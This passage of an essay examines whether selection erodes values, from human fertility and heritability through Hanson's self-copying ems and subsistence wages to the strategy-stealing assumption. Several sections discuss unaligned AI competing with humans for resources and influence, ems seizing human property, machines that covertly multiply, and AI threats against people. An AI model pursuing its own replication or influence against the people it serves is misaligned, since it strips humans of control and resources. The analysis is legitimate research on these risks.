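On this view, Malthus was wrong about the past two centuries because the economy grew faster than the population, which raised income per head, but either rate could change. Bostrom (2009) put growth in the world economy at about 3% a year over the previous three decades and population growth at just over 1%. The economist Theodore Bergstrom raised a similar doubt in 1995. In a passage quoted by Vogl, he wrote of the "disquieting possibility" that low Western birth rates were not a long-run equilibrium.

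In *This is the Dream Time*, an essay on his blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson extends the reply to modern life in general. He thinks our distant ancestors behaved in ways that suited their world and our distant descendants will do so again. The present is an exception, in his view, because wealth protects people from the consequences of their mistakes. They can hold false beliefs and "non-adaptive values" all their lives and still live well. Hanson regards the demographic transition as a leading example of this.

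Hanson argues that the exception must end, first because growth has physical limits. Even if income doubled only once a century, it would grow about 10^3000-fold in a million years, which he thinks is impossible with the atoms in our galaxy. Income growth must therefore slow. If some groups kept multiplying after that, their income per head would fall towards subsistence. Hanson names the Hutterites, the Hmong and the Mormons as groups that already grow much faster than the people around them. He allows that strong central controls could prevent this, and he expects people living near subsistence to be "basically happy" anyway.

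The arithmetic supports the claim that income cannot keep doubling, but not the claim that some group will always keep multiplying. The second claim requires high-fertility groups to keep their children in the group and preserve their customs for a very long time. In *Dreamtime Drift*, written fifteen years later, Hanson says he had failed to notice how much faster culture now changes within societies, and had not thought enough about how painful a return to adaptive behaviour might be. Faster cultural change makes modern behaviour less adaptive, but also makes it harder for any group to stay the same for as long as his original argument requires.

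The reply is also hard to test as it stands, because however many decades low fertility lasts, its supporters can say that selection has not had time to work. Colleran says there is almost no theoretical work on fertility decline from this point of view. But the reply requires that people with large families pass something on to their children that makes them have large families too, and researchers have measured that.

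### How strongly family size passes from parents to children

The usual measure is the correlation between how many children parents have and how many their children go on to have. A correlation of 0 would mean that the first number doesn't help predict the second, and 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship. Among upper-class British families studied in the late nineteenth century, correlations between mothers and daughters ranged from 0.04 to 0.21, according to *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries*. *Intergenerational fertility correlations in contemporary developing counties* also reports positive but usually small correlations.

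The link between parents' and children's family size can weaken as societies modernize. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* finds that in France the link was only half as strong among women born in the 1960s as among those born in the late 1920s. Most earlier studies of rich countries had found that it held steady or grew stronger.

Parents could pass on family size through their genes, their example or their religion. To isolate the effect of genes, researchers compare identical twins with fraternal twins, or adopted children with biological ones. They estimate heritability, the share of the differences in family size within a population that comes from genetic differences. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, report that estimates for modern populations usually fall between 0.2 and 0.4.

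Before the transition, the heritability of family size seems to have been close to zero. Natural selection tends to remove genetic differences that affect the number of offspring, so few would have remained. Contraception and careers then made family size depend more on differences that had previously had little effect on it, perhaps including how much people wanted children or how carefully they planned. Among Danish women born between 1870 and 1910, heritability rose from near zero to as much as 0.4 or 0.5. The transition may thus have created the heritable variation that selection needs to reverse it.

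Collins and Page estimated how fast such a reversal could go, using a standard equation from animal breeding:

change in fertility per generation = h² × (θ − f)

Here f is the average number of children per woman, h² is heritability, and θ is the average size of the families that children grow up in. Suppose five women have one child each and five have three. Then f is 2, but θ is 2.5, because 15 of the 20 children come from families of three. If h² is 0.3, the next generation would have 0.3 × (2.5 − 2), or 0.15, more children per woman than the last.

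Collins and Page's projections assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a common formula for random counts. This makes θ one more than f, so with a heritability of 0.3, fertility rises by 0.3 children per generation, or 0.05 every five years. A country with a fertility of 1.5 would return to 2.1 after two generations. Their median projection puts European fertility at 2.46 at the end of the century, compared with 1.83 in the UN's model, and world population in 2100 at 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion.

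So far, this has not happened. Collins and Richards (2012), in *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population*, proposed that a recent rise in rich countries' fertility was the start of a broad increase to above replacement level. Fertility has since fallen in many of those countries, and IIASA's *Is low fertility really an economic threat?* reports unexpectedly steep declines even in the Nordic countries, once considered models for combining work and family. By Collins and Page's rule, selection alone would have raised Singapore's fertility rate by 0.1 over the decade when it actually fell by 0.37. If the rule is right, other influences must have pushed it down by 0.47.

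This does not prove that selection is absent. Collins and Page warned that cultural or environmental change could delay the rise in fertility, and a steady increase from selection would be easy to miss if other causes were lowering fertility by more. A comment on Overcoming Bias fairly points out that anyone who expects fertility to stay low must explain how culture can keep cancelling an effect that accumulates each generation. *Aggregating the Fertility Transition* finds signs of that effect in 40 developing countries, where changes in the make-up of the population first sped up the decline in fertility and later slowed it.

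Biological changes might also lower fertility. Henneberg and Rühli (2026), in *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility*, argue that modern conditions have weakened the selection that used to remove harmful mutations, and that this is already reducing people's physical ability to have children. If so, a population could evolve a stronger desire for children and still have trouble conceiving them.

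### Whether low fertility can last

Burger and DeLong (2016), in *What if fertility decline isn't permanent?*, criticize demographers for assuming that the decline cannot reverse. Besides natural selection, they point to the increasing resources that modern life demands and to the difficulty of keeping any norm universal in a large and varied population. If even a few groups reject small families, they will have more children than everyone else.

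Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, modelled what might happen next. In their model, people learn from their parents which way of life to prefer, but they can also copy how other people live. As Colleran describes the model, 80% of the population starts with a hidden preference for small families. Once a small-family way of life appears, these people take it up and fertility falls. The remaining 20% have more children, who mostly share their preferences, so after some generations people with those preferences dominate and fertility recovers.

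In the second version of the model, people have several preferences that affect fertility, and new ways of life keep appearing. A woman might inherit her parents' indifference to a career but still have few children because of another way of life that did not exist when her parents were young. Selection has to start again with each change, so low fertility can last as long as the changes continue. Bostrom's forecast, by contrast, was for a world in which technology and society did not change.

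*Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues, 2022) offers a simpler reason why fertility might not recover. Some children of large families choose to have small ones. Let F be the average number of daughters that a high-fertility woman has, and p the share of those daughters who become high-fertility women themselves. If nobody joins from outside, the group grows only when p × F is greater than 1.

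When people move between high- and low-fertility groups in both directions, the whole population can shrink even if daughters closely resemble their mothers. In an example from Arenberg and colleagues, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each, 80% of whom stay in the high-fertility group, while low-fertility women have 0.33 daughters each, a quarter of whom switch to the high-fertility group. The population eventually declines by about 1.3% per generation.

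Value erosion, however, depends more on a population's composition than on its size. In the same example, the high-fertility group eventually makes up about three quarters of the shrinking population. Competition can change which values are common whether or not the population grows.

The next table shows how the make-up of a population changes when, initially, 1% of women have six children on average and the rest have 1.5. Half of the children are daughters and all survive, so the two groups have 3 and 0.75 daughters per woman. The columns differ in the share of high-fertility women's daughters who also have large families. Daughters of low-fertility women all have small families.

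| Share of women in the high-fertility group | 30% of daughters stay | 60% stay | 90% stay | 100% stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| After 2 generations | 1.4% | 5.2% | 11.4% | 13.9% |
| After 4 generations | 1.8% | 19.6% | 57.4% | 72.1% |
| After 6 generations | 2.3% | 37.7% | 83.4% | 97.6% |
| In the long run | 6.7% | 46.7% | 86.7% | 100% |

With 90% retention, a group that starts at 1% of the population becomes a majority within four generations, or about 120 years. With 30% retention, the group shrinks, and its share rises only because everyone else's numbers shrink faster. In every column except the last, people with small families never disappear, because some children of high-fertility parents go on to have small families themselves.

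The long-run shares come from a short formula. If F and f are the numbers of daughters per woman in the high- and low-fertility groups, the high-fertility group's share approaches

(p × F − f) / (F − f)

whenever p × F is greater than f. With 60% retention this gives (1.8 − 0.75) / (3 − 0.75), or 46.7%. Even a fourfold advantage in fertility does not lead to complete takeover unless inheritance is perfect.

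The table also assumes that the high-fertility group will keep having six children per woman. Arenberg and colleagues doubt that such groups will. They examined surveys from 48 mostly developing countries that account for about 60% of the world's births. Among women born between 1950 and 1989, the number of children they had by age 30 declined over time in all but two of the countries. They also divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, education and whether they lived in towns, and fertility fell in all 16. If the most fertile groups also drop below replacement, the population shrinks however faithfully children follow their parents.

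### Religious groups with large families

The Hutterites, a Christian sect that lives in farming communities and opposes birth control, are the usual example of a group that could outgrow the rest of the population. Bostrom cites a 1953 study in which the average Hutterite woman gave birth to nine children. At that rate, and ignoring early deaths, the group would grow even if only 23% of its children stayed in it. A group with 2.4 children per woman would need more than 83% to stay.

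Most religious groups are closer to the second case. Religious Americans have more children than other Americans, yet Arenberg and colleagues report that the share of Americans who call themselves religious fell from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019. More people must have left religion, or grown up without it, than higher religious birth rates could offset. Completed family size also fell by about 20% between American women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s, among religious and non-religious women alike.

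Bostrom also cites a finding that Roman Catholic women had about 20% higher reproductive fitness than women of other religions. An advantage of that size would disappear if more than about one in six of their children left the faith and nobody joined it. So for groups with a moderate advantage, the number of children who leave can matter more than the number born.

Isolation helps a group keep its children as members. Colleran's example is the Old Order Anabaptists, a family of strict Protestant sects that includes the Amish. Young people in these closed communities hear much the same about family life from everyone they know, so the communities can keep having large families inside a low-fertility country. But a group that stays apart from universities, cities and most professions may find it harder to gain wealth and power, and staying apart could become harder as the group grows. It is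 uncertain whether such a group could become a majority without changing.

Even if a high-fertility group like the Hutterites came to make up most of the population, the result would differ from the world of pure fitness-maximizers that the argument predicts. Hutterites see their many children as a sign of divine blessing, and a world full of people like them would still contain worship, friendship and community life. Selection among human cultures would have favoured some values that go together with large families over others that don't. For it to remove everything except the desire for descendants, a group that cared about nothing else would have to grow faster than the Hutterites, and nobody has identified such a group.

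### What carries over to AI agents

The demographic transition is good evidence that creatures produced by natural selection can pursue goals other than reproduction for generations, even when they could reproduce much faster. But several of the conditions that made this possible for humans might not apply to AI agents.

One difference is that humans reproduce slowly. Four human generations take over a century, long enough for new technologies and customs to change what people want from life. Bostrom points out that software needs no time to mature. A program that copied itself once a day would go through six generations in less than a week, and any cultural change that might hold back the faster-growing type would have to happen within that time.

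Human children also often leave their parents' way of life, whereas an exact copy of a program starts with the same goals as the original. The last column of the table shows this case of perfect retention. A type that starts at 1% of the population reaches 97.6% after six generations, and its rivals gain no members from its descendants. In the other columns, imperfect inheritance preserves a low-fertility minority.

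According to Bostrom, evolution would need many generations to give humans a direct desire for descendants. A programmer could give an AI agent that goal immediately, or an agent that could redesign itself might adopt it.

Some of what protected other values among humans could also exist in software. The preference for small families spread even though the people who held it had few children. Values could spread in a similar way among agents if they adopt useful ideas from unrelated agents, or if people replace one design with another because they prefer it. Agents that redesign their successors might also produce some that want different things. How much this protected other values would depend on whether such changes happened faster than agents copied themselves. Among humans, these changes had decades to happen.

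## Would AI agents that copy themselves drive wages to subsistence?

Slow reproduction and a limited desire for children hold back human population growth even when people are rich. Copying removes the first limit and weakens the second, because a few agents that wanted copies could fill a whole labour market. If a company owns the software, only the company has to want the copies. Bostrom concludes that no economy could grow as fast as a population that copied itself freely. A government that promised every copy a minimum income would soon go bankrupt.

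### How copying lowers wages

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, explains the mechanism with the example of an uploaded contract lawyer. An investor offers to pay for a copy of her. She doesn't mind if there are more lawyers like her, so she agrees if she thinks the copy would earn enough to have a life worth living. When wages are high, the copy can even start out in debt for its own computer and pay it off from its earnings.

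The same offer then makes sense for a second copy and a third. Each one adds to the supply of lawyers and pushes the wage down, until it is close to the lowest that any capable lawyer will accept. By then, copies of that one lawyer do a large share of the legal work. Other uploads may refuse to copy themselves, but this won't keep wages up unless the willing ones also agree to hold back, and Hanson assumes there are too many of them to reach such an agreement.

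Copying might stop once wages fall so low that nobody who could do the work thinks a life on them is worth creating. Otherwise it would stop at subsistence, where living any worse would make workers too unproductive to afford even that. With people's present values, copying would stop well above subsistence. Hanson expects selection to change those values, because each fall in wages leaves the copying to those who mind hardship least. Lenders would speed this up by seeking out such people, because they would be the most likely to repay.

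Hanson returned to the subject in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, which calls uploads "ems". In a passage quoted on Econlib, an economics blog, he predicts that their wages would fall to nearly the full cost of the hardware they run on. Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* gives his more exact formula, in which the wage for a job equals the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two capable ems to compete for the work. Training that costs $1 million adds only $100 per copy if 10,000 copies share it. A long education would therefore no longer earn a high wage, and employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do today.

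Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* applies the same reasoning to any machine that can replace a human worker, not only to copies of humans. The machine may repay a debt from its wages or belong to someone who collects them. An owner can ignore what wage the machine would accept, and will run another copy whenever it earns more than it costs.

### A worked example

Suppose a copy costs $1 an hour to run and at first earns $50. Suppose also that wages fall with the square root of the number of workers, so that when there are four times as many, each earns half as much. With n times the original number of workers, the hourly wage is

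w = 50 / √n

Copying is profitable until the wage falls to $1, when n is 2,500. That takes about 11 doublings. A human population that doubled every 25 years would need about 280 years, while software that doubled every week would need less than three months.

This assumes that chips and electricity cost the same however many copies there are. Demand from additional copies might raise their prices, while better technology might lower them. The table compares three cases.

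| Hourly running cost of a copy | Increase in workers | Doublings | Final wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at $1 | 2,500-fold | 11.3 | $1.00 |
| Starts at $1 and rises with the square root of the number of workers | 50-fold | 5.6 | $7.07 |
| Falls to 10 cents | 250,000-fold | 17.9 | $0.10 |

Rising hardware prices stop the copying much sooner and leave wages seven times as high as in the first case. The copies are no better off, because they spend the whole $7.07 wage on hardware and power. A human who needed $5 an hour to live could get by on that wage but not on $1. But if copies bid up the price of energy and land, food would probably cost more too.

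The third case resembles Hanson's growth model, in which computer prices halve every two years. While machines are too expensive to replace people, they make people more productive, and wages rise with the economy. Once machines can do the work more cheaply, wages fall with the price of computers. With Hanson's figures, the world economy would then double every 18 months instead of every 16 years, partly because the supply of workers could grow as fast as demand for them.

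### Who would receive the gains

Low wages are compatible with a rich economy. In a competitive market, each worker earns what one extra worker would add to output. Total output in the first case is then 100√n dollars an hour for each original worker, which gives these figures:

| Per original worker, per hour | Before copying | After 2,500-fold copying |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | $100 | $5,000 |
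| All wages together | $50 | $2,500 |
| Income of owners of land and other inputs | $50 | $2,500 |

The wage falls to a fiftieth of its old level, while landowners' income rises fiftyfold. The copies spend all their wages on hardware and power. That money goes to the owners of computers and power stations, who have their own costs.

An AI worker whose wage only covers its running costs has no money left for music. A landowner can spend her rent on concerts or on more machines, and she collects the same rent either way. Competition for jobs therefore does not, by itself, stop owners from funding values other than fitness.

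Humans would own nearly everything at the start. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), objects to Hanson's description of humans in the age of ems as "marginalized". He argues that nobody would call foragers and subsistence farmers marginalized if they owned 90% of today's financial assets. According to another Econlib post, the two economists came to near-complete agreement in conversation. They expected wages to fall to subsistence for both humans and machines, though humans would still consume far more than subsistence while machines lived on their wages.

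Hanson's forecasts also concern the median income, as he explained in a discussion of *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a post that lists ways to escape subsistence. Someone replied that one individual with half the world's income could preserve much of nature even if everyone else lived at subsistence.

### When ownership stops protecting other values

Ownership doesn't help people who own only their ability to work. Hanson advised his readers to diversify before uploads arrived, for example by trading part of their future wages for other assets. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a possible world in which most humans are idle and very poor, living on small savings or state subsidies. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group guide to the book, calls this unlikely as long as people have some investments, keep most of their property safe and don't multiply too much.

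Humans could find it difficult to keep their property safe. Caplan notes that fast ems would live through millennia in one human year. If each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, he calculates, the chance in any one human year would be about 40%, and humans would have less than a 1% chance of keeping their property for ten years. The calculation assumes that each generation carries the same independent risk, although a legal system that had survived a hundred generations might well survive the next. Hanson is optimistic because ems would depend on the same banks and courts as humans. He observes that short people don't rob tall people, partly because short people might be the next victims. This protection would weaken if ems developed their own institutions. Caplan himself expects employers to choose ems so docile that they would pose no serious threat.

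Taxation could have a similar effect without violence. *The economics of transformative AI*, which summarizes a talk by the economist Anton Korinek, notes that the tax system is designed on the assumption that people have labour income. A government that lost the revenue from taxing labour would probably have to tax capital or land more heavily, and might spend the money on the agents with the most political influence. Bostrom counts laws that unfairly favour non-eudaemonic agents as a subtle form of robbery. Hanson suggested taxing uploads and their copies to compensate people who would otherwise lose out, but noted that, if each copy is counted separately, this would take from the poor to pay the relatively rich.

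Even without theft or taxes, an owner who spends part of her income falls behind rivals who reinvest all of theirs, unless patience can make up the difference. In an earlier post on Econlib (2009), Caplan explains how a family could still stay rich by having fewer children and putting the savings in a trust that holds land or other assets whose value rises with population. Hanson called this "leaving a rich but marginalized lineage". The family becomes a smaller part of the world, but its numbers don't have to fall.

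Owners might also stop paying for the things they once valued. Bostrom points out that their preferences could change over a long enough time, or that their descendants might not share them. He adds that a million people might all want eudaemonic agents to exist in the distant future, but each might spend their money on something else because one contribution would make almost no difference.

### Humans and AI agents as rivals for resources

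Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, treats humans and AI agents symmetrically, whereas economists usually treat machines as tools that belong to people. Darden Ideas to Action's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* explains that in his framework both are goal-oriented entities that use scarce resources and contribute to the economy. For example, a person uses food and housing, while an AI agent uses chips and electricity.

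Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents*, expresses the idea in equations that amount to the following:

Y = F(Aₕ × Lₕ, Aₘ × Lₘ, T)

xₕ × Nₕ + xₘ × Nₘ = Y

Y is total output, and the subscripts h and m stand for humans and machines. L is the labour each group supplies and A is its productivity. T is a resource in fixed supply, such as land or energy. N is the size of each population and x is the amount of output each member absorbs. In the second equation, the two groups together absorb exactly what the economy produces.

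Suppose new machines use 200 units of output. If they add only 100 units to total output, they leave 100 fewer for humans, which is why Korinek describes the case of low machine productivity as competition over resources. If they add 300, humans could have 100 more.

Who would get those extra units depends on who owns the land. In the worked example, the surplus after running costs is largest when there are 2,500 times as many workers as at the start, at $2,500 an hour per original worker. If humans own the land, they receive this surplus. If the land belongs to agents that want copies for their own sake and spend all their rent on making them, copying would continue until there were 10,000 times as many workers as at the start. Output and running costs would then both be $10,000 an hour per original worker, leaving nothing for any other purpose.

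Hanson argues that uploads that copied themselves just because they liked having copies would become numerous for a while, but would lose out in the long run to those that looked for the best return. Selection would still remove what he calls "frills", consumption that does not contribute enough to long-term productivity.

Machines might also divert resources into copying while humans still owned them. In a 2023 model by Ely and Szentes, described in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), machines can make either goods for humans or more machines, and some "mutant" machines tend to multiply faster than they should. If buyers can't reliably tell mutants from well-functioning machines, market prices no longer direct resources to the right uses. To prevent this, humans need to know which kind of machine they have bought, as well as own it.

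### What might keep wages up

A common objection is that AI would also help to build factories, roads and power stations, and so give every worker more to work with. If these other inputs grow k-fold, the wage in the example becomes

w = 50 × √(k / n)

If capital (k) grows as fast as the number of workers (n), the wage stays at $50. But if capital grows 100-fold and copying remains free, the number of workers grows 250,000-fold and the wage falls back to $1. Capital growth therefore keeps wages from falling only while the number of workers grows no faster than capital.

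Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, thinks the AI workforce could easily grow faster than physical capital, because the world's computing power doubles every few years while doubling the American railway network would be an enormous task. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means technology that can replace human workers in every task.) Barnett allows that faster innovation could keep wages rising for many years, but expects it to slow as technology nears its physical limits. Land and energy would then limit production, and wages would fall even if capital grew as fast as the AI workforce. He puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. These are personal guesses about wages alone, and people could also live on dividends, welfare or charity.

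Human wages could stay above subsistence if computing power remained scarce. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do all economically valuable work. In this model, wages depend on the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. If replacing an hour of someone's work takes computing power that could earn $30 elsewhere, an employer should be willing to pay the person up to $30 for that hour. This wage would fall if AI came to need less computing power for the same job. Even if it held steady, wages would make up a shrinking share of the economy as computing power grew and the population did not.

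Some economists reply to fears of automation with comparative advantage, the principle that people gain from trading with AI even if AI does everything better. Barnett accepts the principle but points out that it doesn't guarantee a wage high enough to buy food.

Demand for specifically human work would give stronger protection. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, the first suggestion for what might stay scarce was the "relational sector", meaning work that people value partly because a human does it. In Hanson's growth model, human wages rise with the world economy if such jobs keep a constant share of output. A 5% share would slow growth only moderately, with the economy doubling every 27 months instead of 18. But this demand exists only if people with money care whether a human serves them, and an owner who wanted only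 growth would have no reason to pay extra for a human waiter.

Copies of one mind may not be perfect substitutes for a varied workforce. Hanson grants that a large family of copies could do badly in creative work because its members think alike. Learning a job from colleagues also takes time, which would slow the spread of copies into new workplaces.

Limits on copying could also keep wages up. Hanson expects some families of uploads to control prices by deciding together how many copies to make. This might not help much. In the example, a single owner of all the copies would make the most profit by stopping at a 625-fold increase, where the wage is $2, twice the running cost but 96% below the original wage. The owner would keep the difference between the wage and the running cost. Legal limits could be stricter, but a country that adopted them alone would leave the work to copies elsewhere.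 In reply to *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, Hanson said that strong defences might let some nations restrict their populations and stay rich without raising the world's median income.

Trammell and Korinek's *Economic growth under transformative AI* surveys models whose results range from wages near zero to wages that rise faster than output. Forecasts for the next few years are much milder than Barnett's. In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32% higher by 2030 and wages for cognitive work are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while other wages grow faster. But Korinek expects AI to raise wages until automation passes some threshold, after which they could fall suddenly. Rising wages before then would therefore be weak evidence that they will never fall.

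### Whether a subsistence life would be worth living

Hanson thinks life on subsistence wages could still be good. In a passage of *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes, he writes that poor ems would work most of the time but need not suffer hunger, pain or sickness. They could have excellent entertainment and a comfortable retirement, and they would feel less ashamed of being poor because most others would be poor too. In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, he adds that most people in history were poor without living like slaves, and that an em's surroundings could look luxurious to us.

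Another commenter replied that ems would have such comforts only if the comforts did not distract them from work, since otherwise they would be outcompeted by ems that cared nothing for comfort. Hanson answered that luxurious surroundings need not be distracting. That may be true of a pleasant virtual office, but talking to a friend takes time away from work.

Caplan also doubts that ems would be much like ordinary people. He asks why employers who could copy anyone would not choose "robot-like" workaholics with almost no personal life. He also questions Hanson's view that employers would rarely use pain to motivate ems. Caplan argues that employers rarely do so today because free workers would quit, whereas forced labour under Stalin and Hitler relied on pain. The risk to ems therefore depends partly on whether they could leave their employers.

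Hanson's contract lawyer agreed to the copy because she thought its life would be worth living, and her consent gives it some protection. But competition favours whoever consents at the lowest wage. Some would accept low wages because they love the work, and others because they don't care what happens to their copies. A company that owns its software workers doesn't need anyone's consent to copy them, and if it chose them by output, it would favour those that enjoyed their lives only if enjoyment made them more productive.

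## Can an agent keep its values and compete at full strength?

The central objection to the argument for value erosion is that an agent can postpone spending on its other values until growth no longer matters. Premise 2 says that such spending slows growth. For example, a landowner who spends a tenth of her rental income on concerts falls behind a rival who reinvests everything. But she could reinvest everything too, and pay for concerts later. Any agent with a long-term goal would then have a reason to behave like a pure fitness-maximizer today.

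### Eudaimonians and Locusts

In 2012 Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term future, used a thought experiment to argue that agents can keep their values and still compete. Two neighbouring civilizations start to spread at about the same time through an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as they can. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would compete almost exactly as well as the Locusts, because they could travel at nearly full speed to the most distant galaxies within reach and only then start creating good lives.

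Shulman assumed that both sides would use self-replicating probes, which fly to a star, build factories there and send out more probes. Each probe would have to carry AI software, star maps and a library of technology, perhaps many exabytes (billions of gigabytes) of data. An instruction to create good lives at the end, or just to obey orders that arrive later, might add one part in a billion to the data. Fuel, shielding and machinery would weigh far more than the data storage, so he put the loss of speed at perhaps one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light-years behind. A head start of four days would make up for that, and luck in avoiding meteorites would make a bigger difference.

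Even a trillionth would be too much if the race never ended. But the universe is expanding, and distant galaxies are receding too fast for any probe to catch them. Shulman put the reachable ones within a few billion light-years, which limits how long selection can act on the front. He also expected probes to keep their instructions intact, since computers can compare redundant copies and correct errors. It is harder to say whether agents that redesign themselves would also preserve their goals.

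These figures are guesses about machines nobody has built, and they depend on the Eudaimonians' values travelling as data. A civilization that insisted on carrying living people, or on living well during the journey, would lose far more than a trillionth of its speed. Hanson accepted the argument provided that the Eudaimonians controlled a large part of the front at the start and were patient enough to compete as aggressively as everyone else. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

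### The strategy-stealing assumption

Paul Christiano (2019) stated the idea more generally in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The name comes from a mathematical argument about games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy in such a game, the first player could make any move and then use that strategy herself. The players can't both win, so the second player has no winning strategy.

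Christiano's version concerns unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those of the people it is supposed to serve. It assumes that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous one to gain a similar amount of "flexible influence", which is influence they can later use for any purpose. Suppose people and the AI systems that serve them control 99% of all resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. The people could split into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the unaligned AI, and each group could do what it does. If the 100 competitors are equally good at this, each can expect to end up with 1% of the total, so people keep 99% on average.

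Christiano also listed ways the assumption could fail. If people can't get AI to pursue their goals as skilfully as an unaligned AI pursues its own, they can't copy its thinking. An unaligned AI could threaten to kill people, who might have no equivalent threat to make against software. People also differ in how much they care about the distant future, and those who care less will have less influence over it. Christiano treated this last problem as a one-time loss that doesn't change the basic dynamics. In the comments, he added that some people may hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems a good idea at the time, which is worse than dropping out of the competition.

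In the same discussion, Wei Dai objected that even a one-time loss could destroy much of the universe's potential value. He also doubted that people could copy a strategy too complex or subtle for them to understand, and he argued that an AI that respected its users' mistaken preferences would carry their mistakes into the competition. Christiano replied that he meant the preferences people would have on reflection, such as a wish to gain influence and stay in control of it. The AI would work out for itself which resources were useful, and would know as much about that as its unaligned rivals. If so, people could keep up only by leaving nearly all the competing to their AI systems and checking that they themselves remained in charge.

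An AI agent that pursues its own long-term values would not have to explain its strategy to a slower human. Impatience could still put it at a disadvantage, and economists have worked out how large that disadvantage is.

### What markets select for

In the 1950s the economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued that competition selects for profit-seeking. Whatever a firm's owners want, the firm survives if it makes profits and closes if it keeps making losses, so the survivors behave much as if profit were their aim. Later economists applied similar reasoning to investors. According to the "market selection hypothesis", which Massari traces to Alchian in 1950 and Friedman in 1953, investors with the most accurate beliefs end up with the wealth. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, think people wrongly credit Friedman with this idea.

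Neither version leaves any obvious room for an owner who would rather have music than money. But when Blume and Easley worked out which traders survive in a mathematical model, the traders' tastes mattered less than one might expect. Each trader in the model receives some income every period and can trade it for income at other times. Markets are complete, which means that traders can bet on, or insure against, every possible event. Traders differ in three ways. The discount factor β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a trader gives to the next period compared with this one, so a patient trader has a β close to 1. Traders also have different beliefs about how likely each event is, and different payoff functions, which describe how much they gain from each extra unit of consumption and therefore how much they dislike risk. Each trader has a survival index:

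index = log β − D

D = sum over all events of p × log(p / q)

Here p is the true probability of an event and q is the probability the trader assigns to it. D is zero for a trader whose beliefs are exactly right and grows as they become less accurate. Any trader whose index is lower than another's eventually vanishes, meaning her consumption falls towards zero. She still receives income every period, but she has already sold her claim to it.

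The payoff function does not appear in the index, and it makes no difference to survival as long as every trader finds the first small amounts of consumption enormously valuable. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, prove for a wider range of cases that survival in complete markets depends only on discount factors and beliefs.

Suppose Ada and Ben bet each year on the harvest, which is equally likely to be good or bad. In the simplest version of the model, each trader consumes a share 1 − β of her wealth every year and divides the rest between the two bets according to the probabilities she believes in. Ada's β is 0.99, so she consumes 1% of her wealth a year, while Ben's is 0.96, so he consumes 4%. Ben knows the true odds, but Ada thinks the chance of a good harvest is 60%.

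A good harvest multiplies the ratio of Ada's wealth to Ben's by (0.99 × 0.6) / (0.96 × 0.5), or 1.2375. A bad one multiplies it by (0.99 × 0.4) / (0.96 × 0.5), or 0.825. One harvest of each kind therefore raises the ratio by about 2.1%, even though only Ben's beliefs are correct. The next table shows how wrong Ada's beliefs can be before she stops gaining on Ben.

| Ada's estimate of the chance of a good harvest | Ada's index | Ben's index | Who survives | Typical time for the survivor to go from 1% to 99% of wealth |
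|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (correct) | −0.010 | −0.041 | Ada | 300 years |
| 60% | −0.030 | −0.041 | Ada | 890 years |
| 70% | −0.097 | −0.041 | Ben | 160 years |

The two would be evenly matched if her estimate were about 62%.

Ada's wealth would grow at the same rate whether she spent her 1% on concerts, cathedrals or looking after strangers, but that rate depends on how much she spends. A rival with correct beliefs who consumed nothing would outgrow Ada even if she were well informed, and would go from 1% to 99% of their joint wealth in about 900 years. To match that rival, she would have to spend nothing for as long as the competition lasted.

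Selection of this kind favours patient values without favouring empty ones. An agent that wants a great library to exist in a million years has as much reason to save as an agent that wants only to grow. Values about the present do worse. An agent that wants to comfort a friend who is in pain today can't wait a million years to do it, and if it puts off all such things, it has given them up, whatever it later does with its savings.

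The result has limits even within economics. Blume and Easley assume that the economy's total resources stay within fixed bounds, and warn that their conclusions may fail if the total grows too fast. An economy of self-copying AI agents might grow that fast. Also, when more than three events are possible, a trader who ties with others for the highest index can still vanish because her beliefs lie between theirs.

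Incomplete markets are a more serious problem, because no real market sells insurance against everything that could happen to an AI agent over centuries. Blume and Easley found that when traders can't insure against everything, their payoff functions can affect who survives. In one of their examples, a trader who is far too optimistic therefore saves too much and comes to dominate the market. So selection could act on attitudes to risk after all, and could reward some kinds of error.

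### When to stop saving

A patient agent may also never act on its values. If an agent cares about concerts equally whenever they take place, and resources in its economy double every year, it can have twice as many concerts by waiting a year. This is true every year, so waiting always looks better than spending, and no concert ever takes place. Despite its love of music, the agent would behave forever like a pure fitness-maximizer.

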